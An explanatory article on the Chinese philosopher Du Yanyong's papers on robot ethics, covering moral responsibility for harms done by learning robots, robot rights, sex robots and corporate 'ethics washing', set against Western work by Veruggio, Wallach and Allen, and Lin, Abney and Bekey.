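# Du Yanyong's book on robot ethics and its main arguments

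## What is Du Yanyong's book, and which Western work does it draw on?

Du Yanyong (杜严勇) is a Chinese philosopher of technology who writes mainly on robot ethics, the study of the moral questions raised by designing, making and using robots. The field developed as robots spread beyond factories into hospitals, homes and armies and began to act with less step-by-step human control. Du has written a book and a series of journal papers on the subject. The book's exact title, publisher and chapter list are unconfirmed, so the arguments given here come from the papers.

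The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal of the philosophy, history and sociology of science, lists Du at the School of Marxism of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. (Schools of Marxism teach the compulsory political courses at Chinese universities, and many philosophers work in them.) Du has published on robots since at least 2015, when 关于机器人应用的伦理问题 ("On the ethical problems of robot applications") appeared in the journal 科学与社会 ("Science and Society"). 机器伦理刍议 ("On machine ethics") followed in 2016, and *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* ("On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics") in 2017. The 2017 paper was supported by a funded project called 机器人伦理问题研究 ("Research on ethical problems of robots"). Du's later papers move towards artificial intelligence in general, though one from 2022 is about sex robots. A 2025 paper with Yang Jin discusses ethics washing, the practice of claiming to follow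 ethical principles for show, and a 2026 paper with Lü Yujing discusses paternalism in medical AI.

Most of the vocabulary of robot ethics comes from Europe and North America. Gianmarco Veruggio's "roboethics", Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, and the survey and collection by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey did much to establish it, though they define the subject in different ways.

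### Robot ethics, machine ethics and their terms

Du has used both "robot ethics" (机器人伦理) and "machine ethics" (机器伦理) in titles. The Chinese names differ only by the character 人 ("person"), which turns 机器 ("machine") into the word for robot, but they refer to different projects. In the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe machine ethics as developing ethics for machines, rather than for the people who use them. It aims to give a machine ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it may meet, so that the machine itself makes ethically responsible decisions. When the ethics is for users, people remain responsible for preventing misuse.

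For a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, robot ethics covers whether the hospital should buy it, whether its cameras may record patients, and who pays when it knocks someone over. Machine ethics covers how the robot's software should weigh a delay in delivering urgent medicine against the risk of causing a frail patient in the corridor to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* draws much the same distinction between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that humans make and use, and AI systems as subjects, for which there might be an ethics of their own. The two fields overlap, because how much discretion to give the robot is a design decision that the manufacturer has to justify to other people. Some writers also use "robot ethics" broadly enough to include machine ethics.

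A moral agent is a being whose actions can be judged right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can owe moral treatment. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, because people can wrong it but don't blame it for crying. Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern"), credits environmental ethics with the distinction, which allowed philosophers to include animals and ecosystems in morality as patients without claiming that they have duties. Yang holds that robot ethics has since widened both categories, admitting robots as patients and social robots with moral functions as agents. Much of the dispute about robots is over whether to accept this claim.

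An artificial moral agent, finally, is a machine built to weigh moral considerations in its decisions. The phrase is easy to over-read. James Moor, an American philosopher, showed how much room it leaves in a 2006 article that sorted machines into four grades:

- Ethical-impact agents merely have morally important effects. Moor's example was the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which replaced enslaved boys.
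- Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty designed into them, as an aircraft's autopilot or a cash machine does.
- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and reason with them.
- Full ethical agents have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people ordinarily attribute to one another.

An artificial moral agent in the engineering sense needs to reach only the explicit grade. Du's own papers make sense only if the term is read in some such way. The 2022 paper recommends building sex robots into artificial moral agents, while Du in 2017 denies that growing autonomy and learning ability would let a robot bear moral responsibility on its own. These views are hard to reconcile if "agent" is meant in the full sense, but they are compatible if the term means a machine with moral considerations built into its decision procedure. The robot then weighs the considerations,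 and people answer for the result.

### Ethics for the people who build robots

Veruggio, an Italian roboticist who founded the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, proposed the word "roboethics" in 2002. The first international symposium under that name took place in Italy in January 2004. According to *Robotics Rights and Ethics Rules* (2018), the Scuola di Robotica organised it with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and a pontifical academy in Rome, and invited philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and moralists to help robot scientists lay an ethical basis for designing, developing and using robots.

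After the two days of debate, the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui divided roboticists roughly into three groups. The first had no interest in ethics, because they regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. The second cared about short-term questions of "good" and "bad", which they settled by existing cultural values: a robot should respect people, for example, or help the elderly. Cerqui thought these concerns important but noted that the values behind them were those of present-day industrialised countries. The third worried about long-term, global effects, such as whether robotics would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The scheme is crude, but it explains why Veruggio wanted a public programme instead of leaving the matter to the conscience of individual engineers, since those in the first group have no reason to discuss ethics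 unless the profession makes it part of the job.

EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, gave the programme its institutional form. It funded a workshop in Genoa in early 2006, the Roboethics Atelier, which produced the Roboethics Roadmap. The Roadmap sets out the expected benefits and likely problems of each type of robot, including humanoids, industrial systems, household robots, medical and prosthetic devices, military robots and toys. It covers about the next ten years and deliberately leaves aside whether robots might one day have consciousness, free will or emotions. Roboethics in this sense is an ethics for the humans who design, manufacture and use robots.

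That restriction yields questions that a committee can work on now, and it prevents a company from blaming the robot when something goes wrong. But it leaves out any account of how a machine should decide when nobody is there to decide for it. Du's work on responsibility has the same orientation but considers more parties, adding government agencies and various kinds of organisations to designers, producers and users. Du adds them out of concern about "organised irresponsibility", a phrase that goes back to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck and describes a condition in which many parties contribute to a harm and none is held to account.

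### Building moral considerations into the machine

Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, start from the gap Veruggio's programme leaves. They base *Moral Machines* (2009) on the observation that engineers are already building systems that make choices with moral consequences in situations the engineers did not foresee. If so, waiting for philosophers to settle whether a machine can be a real moral agent is not neutral, because the systems will keep making these choices in the meantime.

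They place machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direct human control. Ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. A machine can have more of one than the other. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has some sensitivity but very little autonomy, because a person reads the advice and acts on it.

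Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for machines with little autonomy and little sensitivity to moral considerations. A gun with a childproof catch is an example, because the catch reflects a moral concern that belongs entirely to the designer. Full moral agency of the human kind is high on both dimensions. Between the two is a broad range called functional morality, in which a machine can monitor and adjust its behaviour in light of harms and duties but lacks full human moral understanding. Machines can progress on either dimension, but problems arise when their autonomy exceeds their sensitivity, because they then act alone in situations whose moral features they cannot detect.

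Functional morality is a deliberately modest concept. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was sceptical of the "Singularity", the predicted moment when machine intelligence suddenly surpasses human intelligence, and wrote that machines capable of following moral principles, let alone understanding them, still seemed remote. Functional morality does not depend on that judgement of the systems of 2011, because a machine can have it to a small degree.

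Wallach and Allen distinguish top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways for an engineer to give a machine functional morality, and a single case shows the difference. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* points out that robots meet ethical quandaries even in quite ordinary situations, and sets one in an assisted-living facility late in the morning. A robot in such a facility might bring a resident her eleven o'clock medicine, and she might refuse it. The robot could accept the refusal, try again later, or tell a nurse.

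A top-down designer begins with an ethical theory and works out what the machine must compute to follow it. If the theory is utilitarian, the robot must estimate the harm of a missed dose, the distress that pestering would cause, the likely effect on the resident's trust, and the probability of each, then pick the option with the best expected total. The calculation has no natural stopping point, because every consequence has further consequences. If the theory consists of duties, the robot might have the rules "respect a competent person's refusal" and "prevent harm". Here they conflict, and the robot needs a ranking that the rules do not include. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, would require the robot to override the resident whenever the dose mattered at all, and few people would want to live in a facility where robots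 did that.

A bottom-up designer doesn't program a moral theory into the robot. The robot learns from many cases, somewhat as a child does, with approval for good choices and correction for bad ones. It may learn to treat a skipped vitamin differently from a skipped heart drug without anyone writing that rule, and it can pick up subtleties that a rule-writer would miss. But it has to make mistakes to learn, and those mistakes could harm residents. It will also learn whatever its teachers actually reward, so if the staff like quiet shifts, it may learn never to call the nurse. And if a relative asks why it let a resident skip a dose, there may be no recorded reason that anyone can inspect.

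Hybrid design combines a few explicit duties with learning how to weigh them against each other. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson had already built something close to this for the choice in the example, though their program, MedEthEx, was an adviser to health workers. It scored each possible response to a patient's refusal on three duties: respect for autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. Scores ran from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The Andersons supplied cases on which ethicists agreed and used a learning procedure to find a principle that fitted them all. The principle was roughly that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

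In the care home, the robot would leave a clear-headed resident alone and call the nurse about a confused one whose missed dose is dangerous. The principle is explicit enough for people to argue with, which is an advantage over pure learning. Applying it still requires someone to judge correctly how autonomous the resident's decision is, and that may be the hardest part of the case. People must also choose the three duties and the ethicists whose agreement supplies the training cases, so even successful machine ethics leaves much of the problem to roboethics.

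### Sorting the problems

In a 2011 survey article, Lin, Abney and Bekey sorted the issues in robot ethics into three groups. *Safety and errors* covers faulty software, hacking and malfunction; their examples include a South African army robotic cannon that killed nine of the army's own soldiers in 2007. *Law and ethics* covers liability, privacy and whether robots should follow a code of ethics. *Social impact* covers lost jobs, dependence on machines and emotional attachment to them.

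The headings overlap. For example, the cannon is a safety failure, but it also becomes a question of liability when the bereaved families look for someone to blame. The scheme still works well enough as a checklist, and it corrects the other two approaches' bias towards individual engineers and robots. An engineer's conduct or a robot's decision procedure doesn't explain what happens to a labour market when thousands of firms automate at once.

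Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012) followed with *Robot ethics*, a 386-page collection that its publisher presents as the first book to bring together prominent scholars and experts from science and the humanities on these questions. Its topics include programming ethics into robots, military robots, liability and privacy. Later parts cover sex, medical care and robot rights, and Veruggio contributes a chapter on roboethics with Abney. The preface, which Lin (2011) posted in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, suggests that the editors thought the book was timely because robots could by then perform surgery, deceive, and identify and shoot trespassers.

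Du's topics fit easily into Lin, Abney and Bekey's categories. The 2017 paper falls under law and ethics, and it uses legal scholarship on driverless cars to support its moral conclusion. Sex robots and medical AI belong mostly under social impact. A Chinese literature review that cites Du's 2015 paper, *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?* ("How should we understand the ethical conflicts of artificial intelligence?"), instead divides the field into moral philosophy, moral algorithms, design ethics and social ethics. Machine ethics has its own category in that division, whereas Lin, Abney and Bekey include it under law and ethics.

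For the ethics of sex robots, Du draws on positive psychology and two related ideas, "positive sexuality" and "positive technology". Du's abstracts show no sign of Chinese philosophy, though some others in the field use it. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内の AI 倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), reports a debate among scholars of Chinese thought over an essay on Confucian robot ethics by Liu Jilu (刘纪璐). *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that the American philosopher David Gunkel has explored the overlap between Confucianism and his own view, which ties a robot's moral standing to its social relations with people.

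## Can a robot be a moral agent, have rights or bear responsibility?

Du approaches a robot's moral status by asking who should be responsible when it does harm. In the 2017 paper on moral responsibility, Du holds people and organisations responsible rather than the robot. The opposite view had some official backing at the time. The legal scholar Feng Jie (2019) recounts in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential reflections on the legal status of artificial agents") that the European Parliament passed a resolution in February 2017 proposing "electronic personality" for intelligent autonomous robots. Du submitted the paper the following month.

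### The argument of the 2017 paper

Du's reasoning has four steps:

1. Robots are gaining autonomy and the ability to learn.
2. Neither of these makes a robot able to bear moral responsibility independently.
3. The responsibility therefore belongs to the people and organisations connected with the technology, namely designers, manufacturers, users, government agencies and organisations of various kinds.
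4. With so many parties involved, someone has to spell out what each is responsible for and set up concrete mechanisms for holding them to it. Otherwise the result is organised irresponsibility.

The abstract gives no reason for step 2, but Feng offers one that would support it. Feng thinks a holder of rights and duties must be able to understand that something ought or ought not to be done, which is different from predicting the consequences of doing it. A chimpanzee that gets hit for taking another's banana stops taking bananas, but it has learned only that taking them leads to being hit. Feng thinks a robot is similar, because its algorithm links one action to permission and another to punishment, and it adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Making it apologise or sending it to prison would be pointless, because it would never come to think "I was wrong".

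If Feng is right, more autonomy and more learning would not help, because a better learner finds subtler regularities but still has no concept of duty. But Feng's evidence is dated. The example is court software that can match a case to earlier ones but cannot understand why like cases deserve like treatment, and a present-day language model can explain that in a paragraph. The explanation may itself be only a learned regularity, but anyone who argues this has to say what human understanding adds. Feng's answer, a will in the moral sense, comes close to restating the claim.

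### A car that learns the wrong lesson

Suppose a company makes and runs driverless taxis and retrains their software every month on recordings from the fleet. In one district, people standing at the kerb outside a market nearly always wait for a gap in the traffic. After an update, the cars slow down less for people standing there. One evening a man steps off the kerb, and a car hits him and breaks his leg. Nobody wrote an instruction to slow down less, and nobody at the company knew that retraining had changed how the cars drove there.

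For Du the car is not responsible and the parties in step 3 are. The abstract names those parties without listing their duties, but in this case the duties might be as follows:

- *Designers* decide what the software may learn from traffic and what no retraining may change. They could have fixed a maximum speed near pedestrians.
- *The manufacturer* decides whether to release the update. It should test the update first, watch for near misses, withdraw the software if they increase, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct what the car had learned.
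- *Users* have duties that depend on their control. A private owner should install updates and respect the stated limits of the system. A passenger in a taxi can do very little.
- *Government agencies* decide what a company must demonstrate before a retrained car goes back on the street, and whether each update needs a new approval.
- *Other organisations*, such as insurers, testing laboratories and standards bodies, decide which tests count as adequate.

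Without duties of this sort, the designers would blame the data after the crash, the manufacturer would point out that the regulator had approved the car, and the regulator would reply that no standard for retrained software existed. Each statement might be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences, but nobody's actions in this example had such consequences. Du therefore wants mechanisms as well as a list.

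The mechanisms for assigning responsibility have to exist before an accident happens. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun argue that the more intelligent a car is, the earlier responsibility for a crash is settled. They want the government to impose a single industry standard for the moral rules in driving software. They also insist that settling responsibility in advance doesn't burden the algorithm's supplier with "original sin". Du's account needs a limit like this, because otherwise "shared" responsibility could mean that the supplier is guilty of every crash.

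The user's share of responsibility is the easiest to get wrong. Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, observe that the law requires drivers to supervise driver-assistance systems throughout a journey, while long use makes people less alert and names like "Autopilot" encourage them to relax. Public opinion may add to the problem. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), Zhai Siming, Wang Lin and Liu Peng ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, who judged the same injury to a pedestrian in three situations: an owner riding in a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Although none of the three controlled the vehicle, participants held the riders in driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, and not because they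 thought those riders had more control. The pattern appeared among both Chinese and Korean participants. A vague rule that "users share responsibility" could therefore put blame on the person least able to prevent the accident.

### The responsibility gap

Step 3 relies on the unstated premise that some person must be responsible if the robot isn't. This doesn't follow, because there may be nobody to blame, as when a sound roof loses a tile in a freak storm.

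In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines produce harms of this kind. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does. But if the machine learns, for instance through a neural network, they cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. Society can then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that some harms have no responsible party.

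Step 2 of Du's argument makes this problem worse. Matthias rules out the manufacturer and the operator, and Du rules out the robot, which leaves nobody to bear responsibility. The literature review by Xie, Chen and Yang (2019) reports that two international bodies, one of them UNESCO, proposed two answers in 2015. One was to make the robot responsible, which has attracted some writers because no human seems able to bear the responsibility. The other was to divide responsibility among everyone who helped to invent, authorise and distribute the robot. Du's answer is of the second kind, and most of the scholars in the review agree with Du that robots cannot bear moral responsibility.

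But if none of the five parties could have foreseen the harm, dividing responsibility among them doesn't make any of them responsible. Anything blameworthy must have happened before the crash. Although the taxi company could not predict that its cars would slow down less outside that particular market, it could predict that retraining on traffic recordings would sometimes teach the cars something dangerous. If it released the update without testing for such changes, people at the company took a known risk with other people's safety, and it is fair to blame them for that. Matthias's premise is plausible for particular actions of a learning machine but much less plausible for kinds of action, and a manufacturer needs to foresee only the kind to have a duty to guard against it.

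The philosopher Yang Qingfeng, interviewed in Xinmin Weekly (2025), wants designers of humanoid robots to fix some basic values rigidly but leave room for unsupervised learning. By the same reasoning, on Du's account, whoever allows robots to learn this way is responsible for that decision.

Du's scheme cannot assign blame in every case. Suppose the designers did set a speed limit near pedestrians, the company tested the update thoroughly, the regulator checked the tests, and the car still hit the man because of an interaction that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody would then deserve blame. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, "if anyone", is morally responsible for such harms, and that qualification seems right.

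The injured man still has claims on others, since compensation does not require blame. Feng describes three ways to provide it: the owner, manufacturer or user can pay directly, they can set up a compensation fund, or the law can require insurance, as it does for motor vehicles. A fund could also pay for what the insurance doesn't cover. None of these requires the robot to be a legal person, because the money always comes from people.

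Shared responsibility probably closes most of the gap, since most harms from learning machines will be of a kind that somebody could have guarded against. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter in a handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, defends the stronger thesis that autonomous AI causes no gap. That seems too strong if it means that somebody is always to blame, but it is reasonable if a harm without a culprit can count as an ordinary accident. Much depends on how common such accidents are. If companies could attribute a large share of injuries to unforeseeable learning, calling them all bad luck would amount to organised irresponsibility.

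### Does the legal majority help?

Du supports the conclusion by reporting that most legal scholars who write on driverless vehicles tend to assign responsibility to manufacturers, sellers and users, and don't regard the car as a responsible party. Du presents this as an additional point in the Chinese abstract, but goes further in the English one, writing that the majority view proves "the rationality of moral responsibility distribution in robot ethics".

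Du's moral conclusion about the car cannot rest on the law's present refusal to give the car legal status, because legal and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. A court can make a blameless manufacturer pay for a defective product because the manufacturer is best placed to bear the cost. A legislature could also give a car legal status without believing that it understands anything. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the civil-subject status of artificial intelligence"), finds no obstacle in legal doctrine to treating AI as a subject of civil law. Compulsory insurance money could serve as its assets, much as registered capital does for a company. Shi sees no urgent need for the change and thinks the decision should depend on whether it serves human interests. If a legislature adopted Shi's scheme, the car would still be the same machine, and Du would have no reason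 to withdraw the moral conclusion.

The two lists of responsible parties also differ. The legal scholars include sellers, whom Du's moral list leaves out unless they count among the "various organisations". Du includes government agencies, which the legal majority does not mention. So the legal consensus supports, at most, the claim that the car is not responsible. It gives little support to Du's most distinctive proposal, the wider circle of responsible human parties.

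Some legal scholars also limit the negative claim to present-day robots. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An analysis of the legal personality of intelligent robots"), treats early AI as a tool but thinks robots that are autonomously conscious and can express a will might one day have legal personality, perhaps starting with particular rights such as copyright. Du can still use the legal literature as evidence that courts can handle robot accidents without putting the robot on trial.

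### Rights without responsibility

Du's argument that robots are not responsible for what they do doesn't settle whether they have rights, unless having rights requires having duties. A newborn, for example, has rights but isn't responsible for anything.

Some writers think rights and responsibilities go together. Sun Weiping (2024), in *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, expects that robots may demand new identities and claim rights previously reserved for humans, and holds that they should then take on matching responsibilities. Feng quotes a 2015 New York court ruling that chimpanzees could not have the protection of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention, because they cannot bear legal duties. Feng accepts this reasoning and applies it to robots. But if it applies to individuals, it would also deny rights to newborns.

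Yang Tongjin separates the two questions by treating robots first as moral patients, for four reasons. People who abuse robots may become crueller to other people. They also damage their own character, as Kant thought a man did if he shot his dog when it became too old to serve him. A robot that behaves enough like a person deserves similar treatment, because we can't observe other people's minds directly either. People who live alongside robots also form a community with them, and exploiting the robots would corrupt it.

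Du could accept the first two grounds without changing the 2017 argument, because they concern what people owe to each other and to themselves. The first is also an empirical claim, and Yang supports it only with an analogy to worries about violent video games, which is weak evidence. In support of the more ambitious argument from behaviour, Yang adds that we already judge companies by their conduct without asking about their motives. Feng objects, persuasively, that a company acts through human officers, whose decisions the law attributes to it, while a robot has no human members. That objection does not apply to the comparison with other people's minds.

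Yang classes social robots, like adolescents, as "imperfect moral agents" who have some of the rights of adults and need adults to supervise and educate them. A footnote restricts this claim to social robots based on strong AI that closely resemble mature humans in appearance, behaviour and reasoning, so it conflicts with Du's view less than it first seems to. Yang's model of a qualified agent is Ava from the film *Ex Machina*, though Yang also counts the real robot Sophia as an early form, which gives Sophia too much credit. A hospital delivery robot falls far outside this class, and Yang and Du could agree that people are responsible for everything it does.

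They disagree about whether any future robot could carry part of the blame. A teenager who breaks a window deserves some of the blame, even if the parents pay. It would be a strain to read Du's word "independently" as allowing a robot a similar share, because Du goes on to say that people and organisations should bear the responsibility "instead".

Following the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, Luo and Li describe AI as a mediator rather than a tool or a person. It makes some features of a situation more noticeable and others less so, and it encourages some actions and inhibits others. A driver-assistance system, for example, encourages the driver to stop watching the road. In their view, responsibility arises across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social surroundings. They call this an ethics beyond anthropocentrism because human intention is no longer its only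 starting point.

This explains the inattentive driver better than a list of parties does, because the design helped to produce the inattention. It is less clear what it would mean for the technical system to hold a share of responsibility. Luo and Li assign all their proposed measures to people. Designers should assess in advance how a product will influence behaviour, users should stay critical of its advice, institutions should audit it, and engineers should make it explainable and controllable. Du could endorse all of these. But the theory that responsibility "emerges" from a network comes close to what Du fears, because a company could use the network as an excuse. Luo and Li's account of later stages is also weakly supported. They predict that superhuman AI may become a quasi-subject and illustrate this with the system that times traffic lights in Hangzhou, but they concede that present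 examples are still far from real moral subjects.

### Artificial moral agents that answer for nothing

In *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*, Du (2022) recommends building sex robots into artificial moral agents. This does not contradict the 2017 paper, because functional morality does not require the understanding that would make it appropriate to blame a machine.

Wallach and Allen's two dimensions also show how limited Du's 2017 claim was. Step 2 concerns only autonomy and learning ability, both of which Wallach and Allen would distinguish from ethical sensitivity. Du can therefore recommend more sensitivity while denying that autonomy brings responsibility. The 2017 claim doesn't settle whether a machine with great ethical sensitivity would bear responsibility. Because functional morality comes in degrees, Du would at some point need a reason like Feng's, that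 the machine still has no grasp of "ought", to explain why no degree is enough.

A robot can also follow moral rules that differ from those for people. Ho Tsung-hsing (2020), in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* ("Rethinking moral anthropomorphism about robots"), considers the view that a robot which behaves as well as a human is a moral agent, and that the same moral rules therefore apply to both. Ho rejects the claim that the same rules apply. A friend may sometimes override your wishes for your own good, and you can resent or forgive the friend for it. A robot is not a person and cannot take part in such a relationship, so Ho thinks it should face stricter limits on acting paternalistically. This fits Du's position well because it places moral constraints on a robot without giving it the standing of a human being.

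The term "moral agent" is still a problem. Feng, citing the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, warns that calling robots moral agents is a way for people to evade their own responsibility. A manufacturer could blame a robot officially called an "artificial moral agent" when it misbehaves. On Du's account this excuse fails, and building the robot this way even adds to the manufacturer's duties, because someone at the company chose which moral considerations to include, how much weight to give each, and what the robot should do when they conflict.

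## Which uses of robots worry Du, and what does Du propose?

Du wrote a paper on sex robots in 2022 and co-wrote another on medical AI in 2026. With driverless vehicles, Du is mainly concerned about who is to blame, while the worry about medical AI is that it may take decisions away from patients and doctors. Du discusses military robots more briefly, in a 2025 paper with Yang Jin about companies that only pretend to be ethical. Du's proposals have shifted from what to build into a robot and what to forbid, the main subject of the 2022 paper, to the 2025 paper's question of why companies that publish ethical principles so often fail to act on them.

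### Sex robots

A sex robot is, roughly, a life-size doll with some movement, speech or software that responds to its owner. Du notes that companies already sell them, and that in surveys from many countries some people say they would have sex with a robot, though the percentage is not high. But even a small percentage of adults in a large country is a big market, and some objections to sex robots concern people who will never own one.

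Du divides the debate over sex robots into five main disputes: whether the robots objectify women, whether sex with a machine that cannot consent amounts to rape, whether the robots deceive their users or the users deceive themselves, whether owning one isolates people from others, and whether opponents should campaign against them.

Objectifying someone means treating a person as a thing to be used. A robot is already a thing, so the charge must be that sex robots change how people treat women or express contempt for women. In *Professor Kathleen Richardson on ethical problems with sex robots*, Murray (2017) interviewed Richardson, the best-known critic, who is an ethicist at De Montfort University and co-founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Richardson compares the robots to prostitution, where only the buyer's wishes count, and thinks they turn that relationship into a product. Technology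 and Society's *Sex Robot Matters* (2017) links sex robots to slavery and reports that sexual exploitation makes up 79% of identified human trafficking.

The trafficking figure shows how bad the existing harm is, but not whether robots would add to it. Some men might buy a robot instead of paying for sex, and others might come to expect women to behave like the robot. The complaint about contempt doesn't depend on whether robots would increase trafficking. It applies most clearly to robots that caricature women's bodies and are always compliant, so it is a better argument against those designs than against all sex robots.

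In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, Eskens (2017) describes the puzzle that starts the dispute about consent. People widely accept that sex is permissible only with valid consent, which explains why sex with children, animals or unconscious people is wrong, since they all lack the capacity to consent. Robots lack it too, but hardly anyone thinks that sex with one is rape. The natural reply is that consent protects beings with a will or interests of their own, and present robots have neither.

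That reply does not address the user's habits, however. A manufacturer could program a robot to resist and then give way, so that its owner could rehearse a rape. According to The College Fix's *‘Divorced from reality,’ says critical law professor*, Anco Peeters and Pim Haselager have suggested the opposite design, a robot that can grant or withhold consent and teach sex education. Such a robot might teach some users to stop when a partner refuses, but users who can restart it or change its settings might learn to treat a refusal as a fault to fix.

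The charge of deception is weak when the buyer knows that the robot's affection is programmed. Self-deception is more plausible, because a person can know this and still gradually come to rely on the affection as if it were real. Xu Hanhui (2024) discusses a Confucian answer by the philosopher Fan Ruiping, who holds that a sex robot cannot be a perfect partner and that people should not regard it as one. Xu raises the difficulty of a future robot that satisfies its owner sexually, gives emotional support and does the housework. If such a robot still isn't a perfect partner, Fan has to say what is missing. Xu also asks how to prevent compulsive use, and whether Confucianism could accept a couple's everyday use of a robot that serves only as a tool.

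The same distinction between tool and partner matters for social isolation. For a severely disabled person with little chance of finding a partner, a sex robot may not take the place of any human relationship. A shy twenty-year-old, however, might use one to avoid learning how to live with other people, so a general verdict on sex robots would be wrong about one of these two cases.

Du suggests basing future research on positive sexuality, positive psychology and positive technology. Positive psychology studies what makes lives go well, instead of concentrating on disorders. Positive sexuality treats sex as a possible source of well-being as well as risk, and positive technology is the design of devices to improve people's experience. This approach is sensible for isolation, since researchers could find out which users become happier or lonelier. It is much less useful for objectification,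 because a robot could make its owner happier while making the owner treat women worse.

### A ban or a set of rules?

The argument for banning sex robots is that their purpose is objectionable, so better design cannot fix the problem. A ban is also easier to enforce than design rules, because inspectors can tell whether a shop sells sex robots far more easily than whether a robot's software handles consent properly. A legislature will also find it easier to act before the industry has grown.

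Du recommends rules for sex robots, which makes sense only if some of them may be built. Du wants engineers to make the robots artificial moral agents, and also calls for a minimum standard for their development and use, better ethical norms, and a comprehensive system of risk prevention.

A sex robot built as an artificial moral agent might, for example, stop when its owner becomes violent or refuse to act out an assault. Headleand, Teahan and ap Cenydd (2019) also argued for artificial ethical agents in *Sexbots*, amid calls for a ban. But Richardson's side can reasonably reply that a robot that sometimes refuses is a closer imitation of a woman with a will of her own, and that its owner has still bought it. On that view, Du's first recommendation makes the product worse.

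The bottom line is easier to defend. It would most obviously forbid robots that look like children, and perhaps also robots made to simulate resistance. But this is a partial ban, so Du and the campaigners both want to forbid something and disagree about how much. Someone who believes that every sex robot degrades women will forbid them all, while someone who thinks the harm depends on the design will forbid fewer. The second view seems better supported, since the claim that all sex robots degrade women doesn't easily account for robots in male form or users who harm nobody.

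Several bodies would have to carry this out. Manufacturers would program the robots, but only a legislature could make the bottom line binding on companies that object to it. Professional associations could write the norms. Risk prevention would need both a regulator with the power to withdraw products and the division of duties among designers, makers and users that Du called for in 2017.

The recommendations have no order of priority for cases where they conflict. To notice violence, a robot has to monitor what its owner does in bed. Reporting what it detects may protect someone else, but it also gives the manufacturer some of the most sensitive data there is. One compromise would be to let the robot stop but never transmit data. That would favour privacy even when the owner is plainly dangerous, a choice that would need to be justified.

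### Companies that only look ethical

Rules are of little use if companies only pretend to follow them. Du and Wu Hong discussed the move from principles to practice in a 2021 paper. Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, cite that paper for the observation that ethical principles for AI look very diverse but actually converge, but argue that the principles and schemes still don't fit together, so a company can pick the set that suits it.

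Yang and Du take the idea of ethics washing from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who modelled it on greenwashing, and analyse it as an action. A company responds to an ethical problem with its product by doing something that doesn't solve it, then uses misleading information to present this as a solution. Suppose a care robot sends video of its users to the manufacturer. The company sets up an ethics committee that never examines the robot, and advertises the committee as proof that it protects privacy. The robot keeps sending the video, when keeping the recordings inside the robot would have solved the problem.

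Ethics washing therefore has two marks, a hypocritical motive and a false outcome, and the example has both. By this definition, a company that sincerely sets up a useless committee is guilty of incompetence rather than ethics washing, though its users are just as badly off. A regulator would do better to look for the false outcome than for hypocrisy, since outsiders can test a robot but can rarely prove a motive.

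Yang and Du think ethics washing is harder to detect than greenwashing because AI ethics lacks an agreed basic value comparable to protecting the environment. Companies can "shop" for principles, choosing standards that their conduct already meets. The damage can also spread further because AI has so many uses.

Yang and Du give the example of the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. An early draft contained red lines against lethal autonomous weapons, against scoring citizens, and, in principle, against AI that people cannot understand or control. DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, pressed for their removal, and the final text left them out. Yang and Du count four ethicists among the 52 experts in the drafting group. They have no doubt that clear red lines like these would help prevent ethical risks, so Du has publicly supported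 a limit on military robots.

#### Why it happens

Yang and Du put much of the blame on incentives. They describe four groups: product makers, those who produce the ethics (institutions, academics and company experts), consumers, and public authorities. The makers want to satisfy ethical requirements cheaply. If nobody can be sure that an expensive safeguard works, an executive has little reason to pay for it, and it costs less to only appear to have one. Consumers and regulators can't easily tell whether a safeguard is real, because the company knows more about the product and checking it is expensive.

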